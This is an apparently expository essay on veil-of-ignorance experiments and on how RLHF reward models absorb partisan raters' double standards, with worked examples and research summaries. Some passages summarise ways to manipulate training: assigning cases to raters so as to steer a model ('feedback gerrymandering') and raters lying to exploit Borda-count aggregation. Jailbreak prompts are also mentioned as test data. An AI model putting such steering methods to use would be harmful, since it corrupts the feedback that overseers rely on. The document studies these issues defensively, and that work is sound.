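Rawls's chooser has no probabilities to work with. He argued that she should choose the rule whose worst position is best, a strategy called maximin. In his theory of justice, this supports the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls also requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

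Suppose a school can run a tutoring scheme in one of two ways, and the numbers measure how well off three equally large groups of pupils would be:

| Policy | Strong pupils | Average pupils | Struggling pupils | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 5 | 55 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks A because 55 is more than 50. Rawls's chooser picks B because 40 is more than 5.

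Someone may choose B because she believes, like Rawls, that the worst-off should come first, or because she is thinking only of herself and is cautious. Suppose the numbers are pounds, and each extra pound adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. If welfare is the square root of the money, A gives an average welfare of about 6.7 and B about 7.0, so Harsanyi's chooser now picks B too.

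When researchers let people choose, few followed either theory exactly. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, describe experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which groups discussed four principles for distributing income. Most groups agreed to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum, and none chose Rawls's difference principle. In the tutoring example, their rule would allow A if the minimum were 5 but not if it were 10. Other researchers have replicated the result, but Paulo and Pölzler caution that these experiments depart from Rawls in several ways. For example, the experiments usually hid only participants' future income from them, not their sex, race or religion.

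### Imagining the veil before judging a dilemma

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants in total, that applied the idea to particular decisions instead of the rules of a whole society. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes one about a hospital that could save nine earthquake victims by taking oxygen away from a patient already receiving it. Half of the participants first imagined that they had a 1 in 10 chance of being the patient and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the victims. They were more likely than the other participants to say they would take the oxygen away, and they considered doing so more moral.

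In another experiment, which involved real money, American participants chose between a charity that could cure two people of blindness in India for $200 and one that could cure one person in the United States. The researchers carried out one randomly picked participant's choice. People who had done the veil exercise chose the Indian charity more often. The exercise also made people more favourable to self-driving cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians.

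A later experiment with the same two steps, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, asked 1,256 Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. Of these, 61% found the choice acceptable, compared with 53% of those who did not do this exercise. Without the exercise, only a third of participants aged 60 or over found it acceptable. Among all participants who did the exercise, the age groups did not differ detectably. This suggests that the veil can reduce people's bias towards their own interests, though fewer than 40 people aged 60 or over did the exercise.

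People may have repeated their first answer to look consistent, as they seem to do when they judge matched pairs. To test whether impartiality mattered, Huang and colleagues asked 735 people to consider a car that could save either nine pedestrians or its passenger. Some imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, and others a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which required the same arithmetic but was not impartial. The first group later gave more support to cars that minimise deaths. This comparison alone can't rule out repetition, because people repeating a selfish first answer would produce the same difference between the groups. The researchers report that their experiments as a whole rule out anchoring (being pulled towards an earlier answer or number).

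Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Moral Decision Making*. They point out that the exercise asked people to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective", and that the option that saved the most people was also the safest for the participant. They prefer to give people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that a participant has a 50% chance of dying whichever way the car goes and no selfish reason to choose either. In their experiments, people who considered both positions were more willing to buy the cars they judged moral, which suggests that the gap in earlier surveys was so large partly because participants saw only the passenger's side. But an even split between the two roles is not impartial in Harsanyi's sense, because it gives one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians combined.

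Greene, Huang and Bazerman's *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* argues that its findings support consequentialist ethics. The support is weak because the paper uses Harsanyi's version of the veil, in which people know the odds of being in each position. Anyone who answers selfishly and prefers a 9 in 10 chance of being saved to a 1 in 10 chance will choose to save the larger group. A willingness to sacrifice one person for many also doesn't show that someone is impartial in general. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people who accepted such sacrifices were no more impartial than others about matters such as giving to charity.

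### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In those experiments, people only imagined not knowing their position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) made the ignorance real in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. In five online studies, British participants each joined a group of four whose members earned money by harvesting trees in separate fields. Some fields had many more trees than others. The other three members were computer programs, but in most of the studies the participants believed they were people.

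Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. One principle was to help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. The other was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Participants were randomly assigned to learn which field they had either before or after choosing.

The table shows how much not knowing whom a choice would favour raised people's odds of choosing to help the worst-off, and their odds of keeping their original choice later when it no longer benefited them personally. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 50% chance to 72%.

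| Study | People analysed | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 776 | Same as Study 1, but larger | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No detectable difference |
| 5 | 196 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

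Studies 2 and 3 are better guides to the size of the effect than Study 1, whose estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In Study 5, participants saw charts of who would gain but no description of the principles, so the effect may depend partly on wording such as "most disadvantaged".

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness drove these choices more than caution did. In Study 1, by one statistical measure, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their general attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people wrote their explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just chosen to help the worst-off is likely to mention fairness. Study 4 also points towards caution, because the veil made participants more likely to help the worst-off even though they knew they were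 playing with bots, which cannot be treated unfairly.

### When people learn their position

The last column of the table comes from a second, hypothetical round. The researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice but would lose out by repeating it. In Study 2, among such people who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. But among those who had first chosen to collect as many trees as possible, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of those who had known their field did so again.

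Weidinger and colleagues read this as evidence that people endorse what they choose behind the veil, but some of the gap between 66% and 30% may have a simpler cause. People who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the worst-off purely for their own benefit, then switch once they had a good one. Suppose that of every 100 people who chose this way, 30 sincerely held the principle and 70 were following their own interests. Behind the veil, those 70 would not know which principle would benefit them. If half of them still chose to help the worst-off, 30 of the resulting 65 would keep their choice, or 46%. If only 15 of the 70 did, the figure would be 67%, even though the veil had made no one more committed. The number could be that low because the other principle produced more trees overall and so a larger expected bonus.

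An Italian experiment found that judgments changed considerably once people had a role. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, asked 239 people to choose between three emergency manoeuvres for a self-driving car with one passenger and three pedestrians in its path. Each manoeuvre gave the four people different chances of survival:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 |
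|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Protect the worst-off | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% |

Everyone first saw the percentages without knowing which belonged to the passenger, a setup meant to resemble Rawls's veil. They then saw the table with the roles labelled, as in Harsanyi's version, but still did not know which person they would be. Finally, the researchers told half of them that they were the passenger and the rest that they were a pedestrian.

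The researchers expected people to protect the worst-off more often behind the first veil than behind the second, but support for that option was 33% behind the first and 42% behind the second. Support for saving the most people fell from 64% to 52%. The experiment is not a clean test of the two theories, because everyone saw the scenarios in the same order. Both versions also told people that they had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, whereas Rawls's chooser would be given no odds.

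The last step had a larger effect. Among people who were now the passenger, 28% chose to save the most people, compared with 72% of those who were now pedestrians. So a person who makes a choice behind the veil may not stand by it when she learns that it will harm her.

### Veil choices as training data

No developer appears to have published a language model trained on choices that people made behind a veil, though such data could be useful. According to *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models often divide resources differently from how people prefer, but telling a model how many people had picked each option significantly changed its choices. A developer could supply principles chosen behind a veil in the same way, or use them to write the guidelines that a model learns to follow.

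Real ignorance is harder to create outside a game. A rater who supports one party can imagine supporting the other, but she still knows which one she supports. The nearest substitute is to hide the parties' names, as in blinded ratings, but this removes information about the case rather than about the rater.

Her attitude to risk would still affect her choice, as the tutoring example showed. The developer could check this by also offering her the same options as a gamble with only her own money at stake. If she takes that gamble but protects the worst-off in the group, caution is not the reason she protects them. Weidinger and colleagues cite a similar experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, in which people gave the worst-off more priority when other people's outcomes were also at stake. This suggests that choices behind a veil partly reflect concern for others.

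The veil does not correct raters' factual beliefs either. If a rater believes the other party breaks election rules far more often than her own, she may choose harsh treatment for every breach because she expects it to fall mostly on her opponents. A veil that also hid facts about the two parties would prevent this. Paulo and Pölzler call a veil "thin" if it hides only facts about the chooser, and "thick" if it also hides basic facts about her society. But a rater behind a thick veil may know too little to choose a sensible rule, so it would often be better to tell her the relevant facts, such as how many breaches each party had committed.

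The exercise may also lead people to answer what they would want for themselves instead of what is right. In the ventilator experiment, 77% of people who did the exercise wanted the doctor to treat the younger patient if they might be either one. Minutes later, only 61% of them called that decision morally acceptable. At least 16% therefore wanted a decision that they did not consider morally acceptable. Some may have thought that the older patient had a claim because he had arrived first. If a developer recorded only the first answer, the model would learn to ignore that claim.

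The veil also stops people from acting on their loyalties. An American who thinks she should help her compatriots first cannot act on that belief while she imagines she might be any of the three people the charities could cure. Anyone who accepts the defences of partiality will think this removes a moral reason as well as a bias. The problem is smaller when people choose general rules. A person who does not know which family she will belong to might well choose a rule that lets parents put their own children first, since she would probably want parents who did. Developers should therefore be wary of using the veil to settle individual cases between friends or relatives, but they could use it to ask what loyalty a rule should allow.

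Harsanyi's version can recommend favouritism between political parties. Suppose 70% of a town supports one party, and a rule that excuses only that party's breaches makes each of its supporters better off by 10 and everyone else worse off by 10. The average gain is 4, so a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone would prefer this rule to an even-handed one that leaves everyone unaffected. Rawls's chooser would reject it because it makes the minority worse off. Harsanyi could reply that unfair elections do wider damage that these numbers leave out, but a developer shouldn't rely on raters to consider that damage. The developer could instead ask raters to imagine an even chance of supporting either party, although this gives each member of the smaller party more weight than each member of the larger one.

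People who have set their interests aside may still disagree. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises a laboratory experiment in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. Doing so made them less selfish but pushed their judgments of fairness further apart, because they held different ideals. Knowing what their peers had chosen did not reduce the division. A developer who collected data this way might get fewer self-serving judgments but more disagreement over principle, and would still have to decide whose principle the model should follow.

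## What a reward model learns from raters who favour their own side

Until developers collect judgments behind a veil of ignorance, reward models will learn mostly from raters who know which side they are on. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what standard training does with such data. They introduced the idea of hidden context, which is any information that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input.

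They list four sources of it: facts that raters can see but the AI system can't, instructions that differ between batches of data, differences in raters' preferences, and raters' errors. A rater's party loyalty could count as a preference or as a cause of error. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it applies whether or not the rater would stand by the reversal.

### What the scores measure

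In the main example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of welfare from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 1.2 units, yet 80% of customers prefer an answer that leaves them out.

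A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average welfare from comparisons alone. Raters split evenly over a response whether half gain 3 and half lose 1, or half gain 1 and half lose 3, but the response does good on average in the first case and harm in the second. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long raters take to choose as extra information about how strongly they feel. That might help the low-income students, but a partisan who answers quickly may only be showing her loyalty. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

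Their central theorem shows that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count instead of average welfare. This holds when the developer has unlimited data, raters compare every pair of responses equally often, and the reward model can give each response its own score. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule that produces the same ranking.

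Training raises a response's score when the reward model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the highest Borda count also has the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what it means for RLHF when the raters' circumstances are hidden.

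With three or more responses, the Borda count can favour a compromise. Suppose raters compare answers that call the leafleting trivial, minor or serious, and 60% of them rank the answers in that order. The other 40% put "minor" first, "serious" second and "trivial" last. "Trivial" beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. "Minor" beats "trivial" 40% of the time and "serious" every time, so its Borda count is 70%, the highest of the three, although most raters prefer "trivial". If the developer had left out "serious", "trivial" would have won. Halpern and colleagues note that critics think the rule favours bland options for this reason.

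Real reward models can't set each score independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can give the lower score to a response that every rater prefers. The theorem therefore describes real systems only approximately, though the learned scores closely followed the Borda count in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

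### The majority's double standard

When raters compare only two responses, each response's Borda count is its share of the votes, so the majority's choice gets the higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters support party A and 40% support party B. They compare an answer that condemns a breach of election rules with one that excuses it. Each rater prefers the condemning answer with probability 0.1 if the breach helped her own party, and 0.9 if it helped the other. The condemning answer's share of the comparisons is then:

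- when A gains, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%
- when B gains, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

The prompt names the party that gained, so the reward model can learn different scores for the two versions. It learns the majority's double standard of excusing A's breaches and condemning B's. Every rater is strongly biased, but the two sides' biases mostly cancel out, so the split looks like mild disagreement.

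Later training can make the difference much larger. A 58% share corresponds to a lead of about 0.32 points, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 25 when β, the strength of training, is set to 10. A language model that began equally likely to give either answer would end up condemning A's breaches 4% of the time and B's 96% of the time. Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. With enough raters per pair, this would turn a 58% majority into a unanimous one before training began.

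Changing the voting rule would not help. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which, without scoring responses, looks for a model whose responses do well in comparisons against any alternative. The basic form of this method also picks the majority's choice when there are only two responses.

Now suppose that one rater in ten condemns every breach, whichever party it helps, and the rest divide as before, so that 54% of all raters favour A and 36% favour B. The condemning answer gets 47.8% when A gains and 62.2% when B gains. The principled raters make the reward model stricter with both parties, but the double standard remains, because the condemning answer still wins only when B gains. For it to win in both versions, about 14% of raters would have to be principled, and it would still win by more when B gained.

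### Averaging over both versions

A developer could remove the biased raters or, as Community Notes does, look for judgments that both sides share. It would be simpler to keep all the raters and either average the results over the two versions of the case or give the two sides equal weight.

Averaging 47.8% and 62.2% gives 55%. Each partisan rater condemns one version with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, so she averages 50% and favours neither answer. The overall average is above 50% only because 10% of raters always condemn. The developer could enter each recorded comparison twice, once under each party's name, so that the reward model has no reason to score the versions differently. The condemning answer would then lead by only 0.2 points, but training with β at 10 would raise its chance from 50% to 88%.

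This gives a small minority a lot of influence, and that minority may be wrong. If the same 10% excused every breach instead, the average would be 45% and the model would learn to excuse both parties.

Balancing changes the raters' weights instead, so that each side counts for 45% and the principled raters for 10%. If both sides are equally biased, this also gives 55% for each version. If B's supporters are only mildly biased, condemning their own party's breaches with probability 0.4 and A's with probability 0.6, balancing gives 41.5% when A gains and 68.5% when B gains. The gap is smaller than without balancing (37% and 73%), but the reward model still learns to be more lenient when A gains, because A's supporters are more biased than B's. Averaging over the versions still gives 55%.

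| Raters and remedy | Condemned when A gains | Condemned when B gains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 42% | 58% |
| 54% A, 36% B, 10% principled | 47.8% | 62.2% |
| Same raters, averaged over versions | 55% | 55% |
| Same raters, sides balanced | 55% | 55% |
| B's raters less biased, sides balanced | 41.5% | 68.5% |
| B's raters less biased, averaged over versions | 55% | 55% |

Unequal bias is a realistic worry, since liberals showed a much larger double standard than conservatives over abortion protests. A developer who balances raters by party could therefore get even-handed results on some issues but not others.

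To balance the sides, the developer must know which side each rater is on, and many raters may not want to say. Averaging needs no personal information, and it avoids the problems of joint evaluation because no rater has to see both versions. But it needs a matched version of every case, which can be hard to write for a question about a real event.

### When the biases fail to cancel

Averaging always gives the two parties the same standard. Whether that standard reflects the principled raters depends on three further assumptions.

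The first is that each partisan is as lenient towards her own side as she is harsh towards the other. Suppose instead that partisans condemn 10% of their own side's breaches and 70% of the other side's. Their average is 40%, and adding the principled raters raises the total to only 46%, so the reward model learns to excuse everyone. A neutral case, such as a breach by an independent candidate, would help show whether the average is too lenient or too harsh.

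Averaging also assumes that similar raters judge both versions. If partisans judged only their own party's breaches, perhaps because they chose cases that interested them, the condemning answer would get 19% in each version. The data would look even-handed only because raters on both sides were excusing their own party.

Party quotas do not fully solve this. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever assigns cases to raters can steer a model even when every rater is honest. In a simulation using existing ratings of chatbot safety, 104 people each judged three responses, and each response got three judgments. The number of men and women judging each response stayed fixed. An algorithm used people's past ratings to predict who would call which response unsafe, and assigned the responses accordingly. The share of new responses that the trained model flagged as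 unsafe rose from 16% to 72% in one split of the data, but only from 0% to 5% in another.

A manipulative developer could use the same trick on a politically balanced panel by sending A's strongest supporters and B's weakest ones to the cases where A gains. Liu and colleagues found a partial defence in a second dataset, in which people rated hazards in road videos. When a rule that did not use past ratings set half of the assignments, the gap between models steered towards high and low scores fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points out of 100. Assigning all cases at random would prevent this kind of steering, though a small panel could still be lopsided by chance.

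The last assumption is that the two versions have no morally relevant differences. Suppose B's volunteers had received two warnings and A's had received none. Impartial raters might condemn A's breach 30% of the time and B's 80% of the time. Averaging would replace both figures with 55%, and the reward model would learn to ignore the warnings. Averaging would also erase the distinctions drawn by raters who think that past injustice gives some victims a stronger claim to protection, or that a protest's cause affects which tactics are acceptable. In cases about family loyalty, the two versions would have to swap the whole relationship, not only the names.

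Even when averaging works, equal treatment comes from the developer's decision, not the data. A rater might not mind whether the model is strict or lenient about leaflets, as long as it treats both parties the same, but she cannot express this when asked about a single case. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, however many the developer collects.

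They suggest asking people directly for their priorities and letting them say when they are undecided. In their simulations, such reports considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. A "can't decide" option might also reveal raters who feel torn between loyalty and fairness, and who would look like simple partisans if they were forced to choose.

### Evidence or authority

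Whether a developer should correct for raters' partiality depends on why the developer consults them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters may have. They may extend the developer's own judgment to more cases than the developer could review alone. They may provide evidence about facts, including moral facts. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide how the model behaves.

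If raters are extending the developer's judgment and he wants one standard for both parties, raters who apply a double standard are not following instructions. If they are supplying evidence, their loyalty is a known source of error, and averaging the two sides is a sensible correction as long as the errors cancel. If they have the authority to decide, a developer who averages away a majority's considered view is overruling the people he asked. In the example, giving the two sides equal total weight also gives each of B's supporters 1.5 times the weight of each of A's, which is hard to justify if everyone is supposed to have an equal vote.

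Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and giving raters the role that fits each part. In the leaflet case, raters could supply evidence about how much the leaflets affected voters, and have authority over how strictly the town should enforce its election rules. The developer could ask about enforcement without naming a party. That would respect the majority's view of the rule without letting the majority set a stricter rule for its opponents.

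### Scores with a spread

A single score gives a developer no warning that raters were divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

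Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the standard deviations are large, the chance stays near 50% even if the means are far apart. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten possible scores.

The researchers measure the effect of hidden context with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. The rest comes from whatever the reward model can't see. They tested the method on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Even when the two sets were mixed, the prompts revealed which criterion each rater had used, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to get a harmful answer. To hide the criterion, the researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the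 data by the opposite one.

With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The method detected the conflict without any information about the two criteria. This was a favourable test because the researchers had built a large conflict into the data.

The spread can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers). An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each distribution, reduced this to 20% with the first version and 13% with the second. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by only about two percentage points.

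The method did less well on disagreements that arose naturally. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models favoured one response about as decisively when people disagreed as when they agreed. The paper also scored each method on how well it picked out the pairs that people disagreed about, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. The original mean-and-deviation method scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets. A version that also used ties and the strength of each preference scored 0.62 and 0.58, and a model trained on ratings from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on the one dataset that had them.

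Even a perfect detector of disagreement could not tell whether partisanship was the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common cause of disagreement was response length, which contributed to about 40% of the divided cases they examined. A wide spread on the leaflet question could mean that raters favour their own parties, that they sincerely disagree about election rules, or that one answer is long-winded.

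Raters can also be partial when their scores have a narrow spread. If 95% of raters supported party A, the condemning answer would get 14% when A gained and 86% when B gained. The raters would largely agree within each version, so a method that looks for disagreement would find little, even though the double standard would be almost complete. The developer would have to compare the two versions' average scores to find it.

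The method also can't measure the spread from one pair of responses. A 42% share could come from a small difference in means with a small spread or a large difference with a large spread, and only comparisons with other responses can distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues describe a related result in which one comparison per rater can't distinguish indifferent raters from raters evenly split between strong opposing views, but two comparisons per rater can under certain conditions.

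### Raters who misreport on purpose

The raters so far have been biased but honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the earlier example with three answers, 60% of raters liked "trivial" best, but "minor" won with a Borda count of 70%. If everyone in that 60% falsely claimed to prefer "serious" to "minor", the Borda count of "minor" would fall to 40% and "trivial" would win with 60%. "Trivial" would still win if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

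Few paid raters know enough about the other raters and the training method to gain an advantage by voting falsely. Such a plan is more plausible when an organised group floods a public feedback system. If raters choose between only two answers and vote on each question separately, lying gains nothing, because a false vote can only help the answer the rater likes less.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage such lying could do. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can get a better result by misreporting. With one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. However, with k raters, any strategyproof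 method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

Another option is to pay raters for reporting their opinions truthfully, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that do this even when there is no known right answer. These schemes might deter strategic raters, but they would not help with sincere partisans, who already report what they think.

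Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no payments. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. The median limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating, because making an extreme view more extreme doesn't change the middle one. Under some assumptions, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as the number of raters and the amount of data grow.

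Using a median has mixed effects in the worked example. Suppose the developer estimates how much each rater favours party A over party B and takes the median. When A's supporters make up 54% of raters, the middle rater is one of them, so the majority's double standard remains. When the two sides have 45% each, the middle rater is one of the principled 10%, who favour neither party. This holds even if B's supporters are less biased than A's, the case in which simple balancing failed. But the median also discards the principled raters' view that breaches are serious, because the other 90% lean neither way on average. The reward model would treat the parties alike and have no preference between condemning and excusing breaches. The developer would also need enough judgments from each rater to estimate individual preferences.

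*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that two simpler methods are fully strategyproof when each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. One takes a separate vote on each question, and the other follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Neither would produce impartial answers here, because separate votes would excuse A's breaches and condemn B's, and a randomly chosen rater would be a supporter of A 54% of the time.

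Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. A limit on harm to B's supporters might rule out the double standard even though the majority prefers it. To set that limit, the developer would have to estimate how much a biased answer harms the people it disadvantages, and comparisons alone do not contain that information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resisting strategic manipulation and fairly combining conflicting preferences among the field's unsolved problems.

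## Discarding or correcting the raters who reverse

Instead of averaging every rater's judgments, a developer could drop the raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The actual effect seems to have been smaller, and the inconsistency they measured includes much more than reversals that depend on who benefits.

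### Removing half the raters

The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 online participants each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system. The scale ran from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). To study disagreement, Li and colleagues had a language model write thousands of requests at eleven levels of harm and took most of the final set from the middle levels.

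To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as child harm and privacy. They calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within each theme where that person had rated at least five requests. They compared this variation with a random baseline for the same person, because some people use more of the scale than others. They classified people whose variation was high relative to their baseline as inconsistent.

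The filter dropped every rater above the median, or about half of them. The raters it kept were more consistent and had rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the raters it dropped, so the filter would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To see how filtering raters would affect verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called it harmful if most of the five had rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% appears to add these together, since 28 out of 150 is about 18.7%. Keeping only the consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because verdicts on borderline requests change easily.

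The filter also may not have removed the worse half. Requests on the same theme differed in how harmful they were, so a careful rater's scores should vary. Suppose one request asks how a school records grades and another asks for pupils' personal details. A careful rater might score them 20 and 70, while a careless one scores both 70 because both mention children's records. The careless rater would look more consistent and stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but some of those raters may only have been paying more attention to detail.

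A cleaner measure, which the filter did not use, is how consistently people rate requests that differ only in wording. The researchers found three pairs of such requests, and the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

### Why a loyal rater can pass

None of these measures tests whether a rater's judgment depends on who benefits. They pick up guesswork, sensitivity to wording and some reasonable distinctions, and they can miss a double standard. A rater who always excuses her own party's leafleting and always condemns the other party's would give the same answers if she saw the same questions again, so a test that repeats questions would class her as reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' politics did not predict their inconsistency, but this doesn't rule out partisanship, because a comparison of left with right would show no difference if strong partisans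 on both sides were equally inconsistent.

The cheapest check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to show each rater 15 to 20 items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer could replace the repeats with matched pairs for about the same cost, apart from the work of writing them. If a careless but even-handed rater reversed on six pairs, all six reversals would help the same party only about 3% of the time. On a panel of thousands, the check would still flag some of these raters.

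In the earlier panel of two rival parties and a principled minority, removing everyone who reverses leaves only the tenth of raters who always condemn. The reward model would get a clear signal, but from a group that does not represent the other nine-tenths.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models, and the usual test, how accurately a model predicts other recorded preferences, may not settle it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after flipping some of the recorded preferences at random. With 10% flipped, one model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although its preferred response changed in about 11% of pairs. Removing bad data might therefore barely improve accuracy. It could even reduce accuracy if the test data contain the same double standard as the training data, because a reward model that has learned the double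 standard will predict the test data better.

### Giving biased judgments less weight

The alternative is to keep every judgment and trust some of them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

Here b, which the paper writes as β, is the assumed rationality of the judgment. When b is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When b is 0.25, a rater picks a response that leads by 2 points only 62% of the time, instead of 88%. When b is 0 she is tossing a coin, so the reward model learns nothing from her choice. Developers normally use the same value for every judgment, but Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

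b = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the response the rater chose reflects a bias. The threshold t is the value of D at which b equals one half, and k sets how sharply b falls around that point. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a judgment with a D of 0.2 gets a b of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

The researchers tested this on questions that have a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The larger of two datasets contained about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases. The researchers simulated all the raters by recording a preference for the biased answer three times out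 of four.

A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training and 1.8% of the time after training with b fixed at 1. When b varied during training, it gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, and 53.5% even when five out of six recorded preferences were biased. The differences were in the same direction on the smaller dataset, though its test had only 21 questions.

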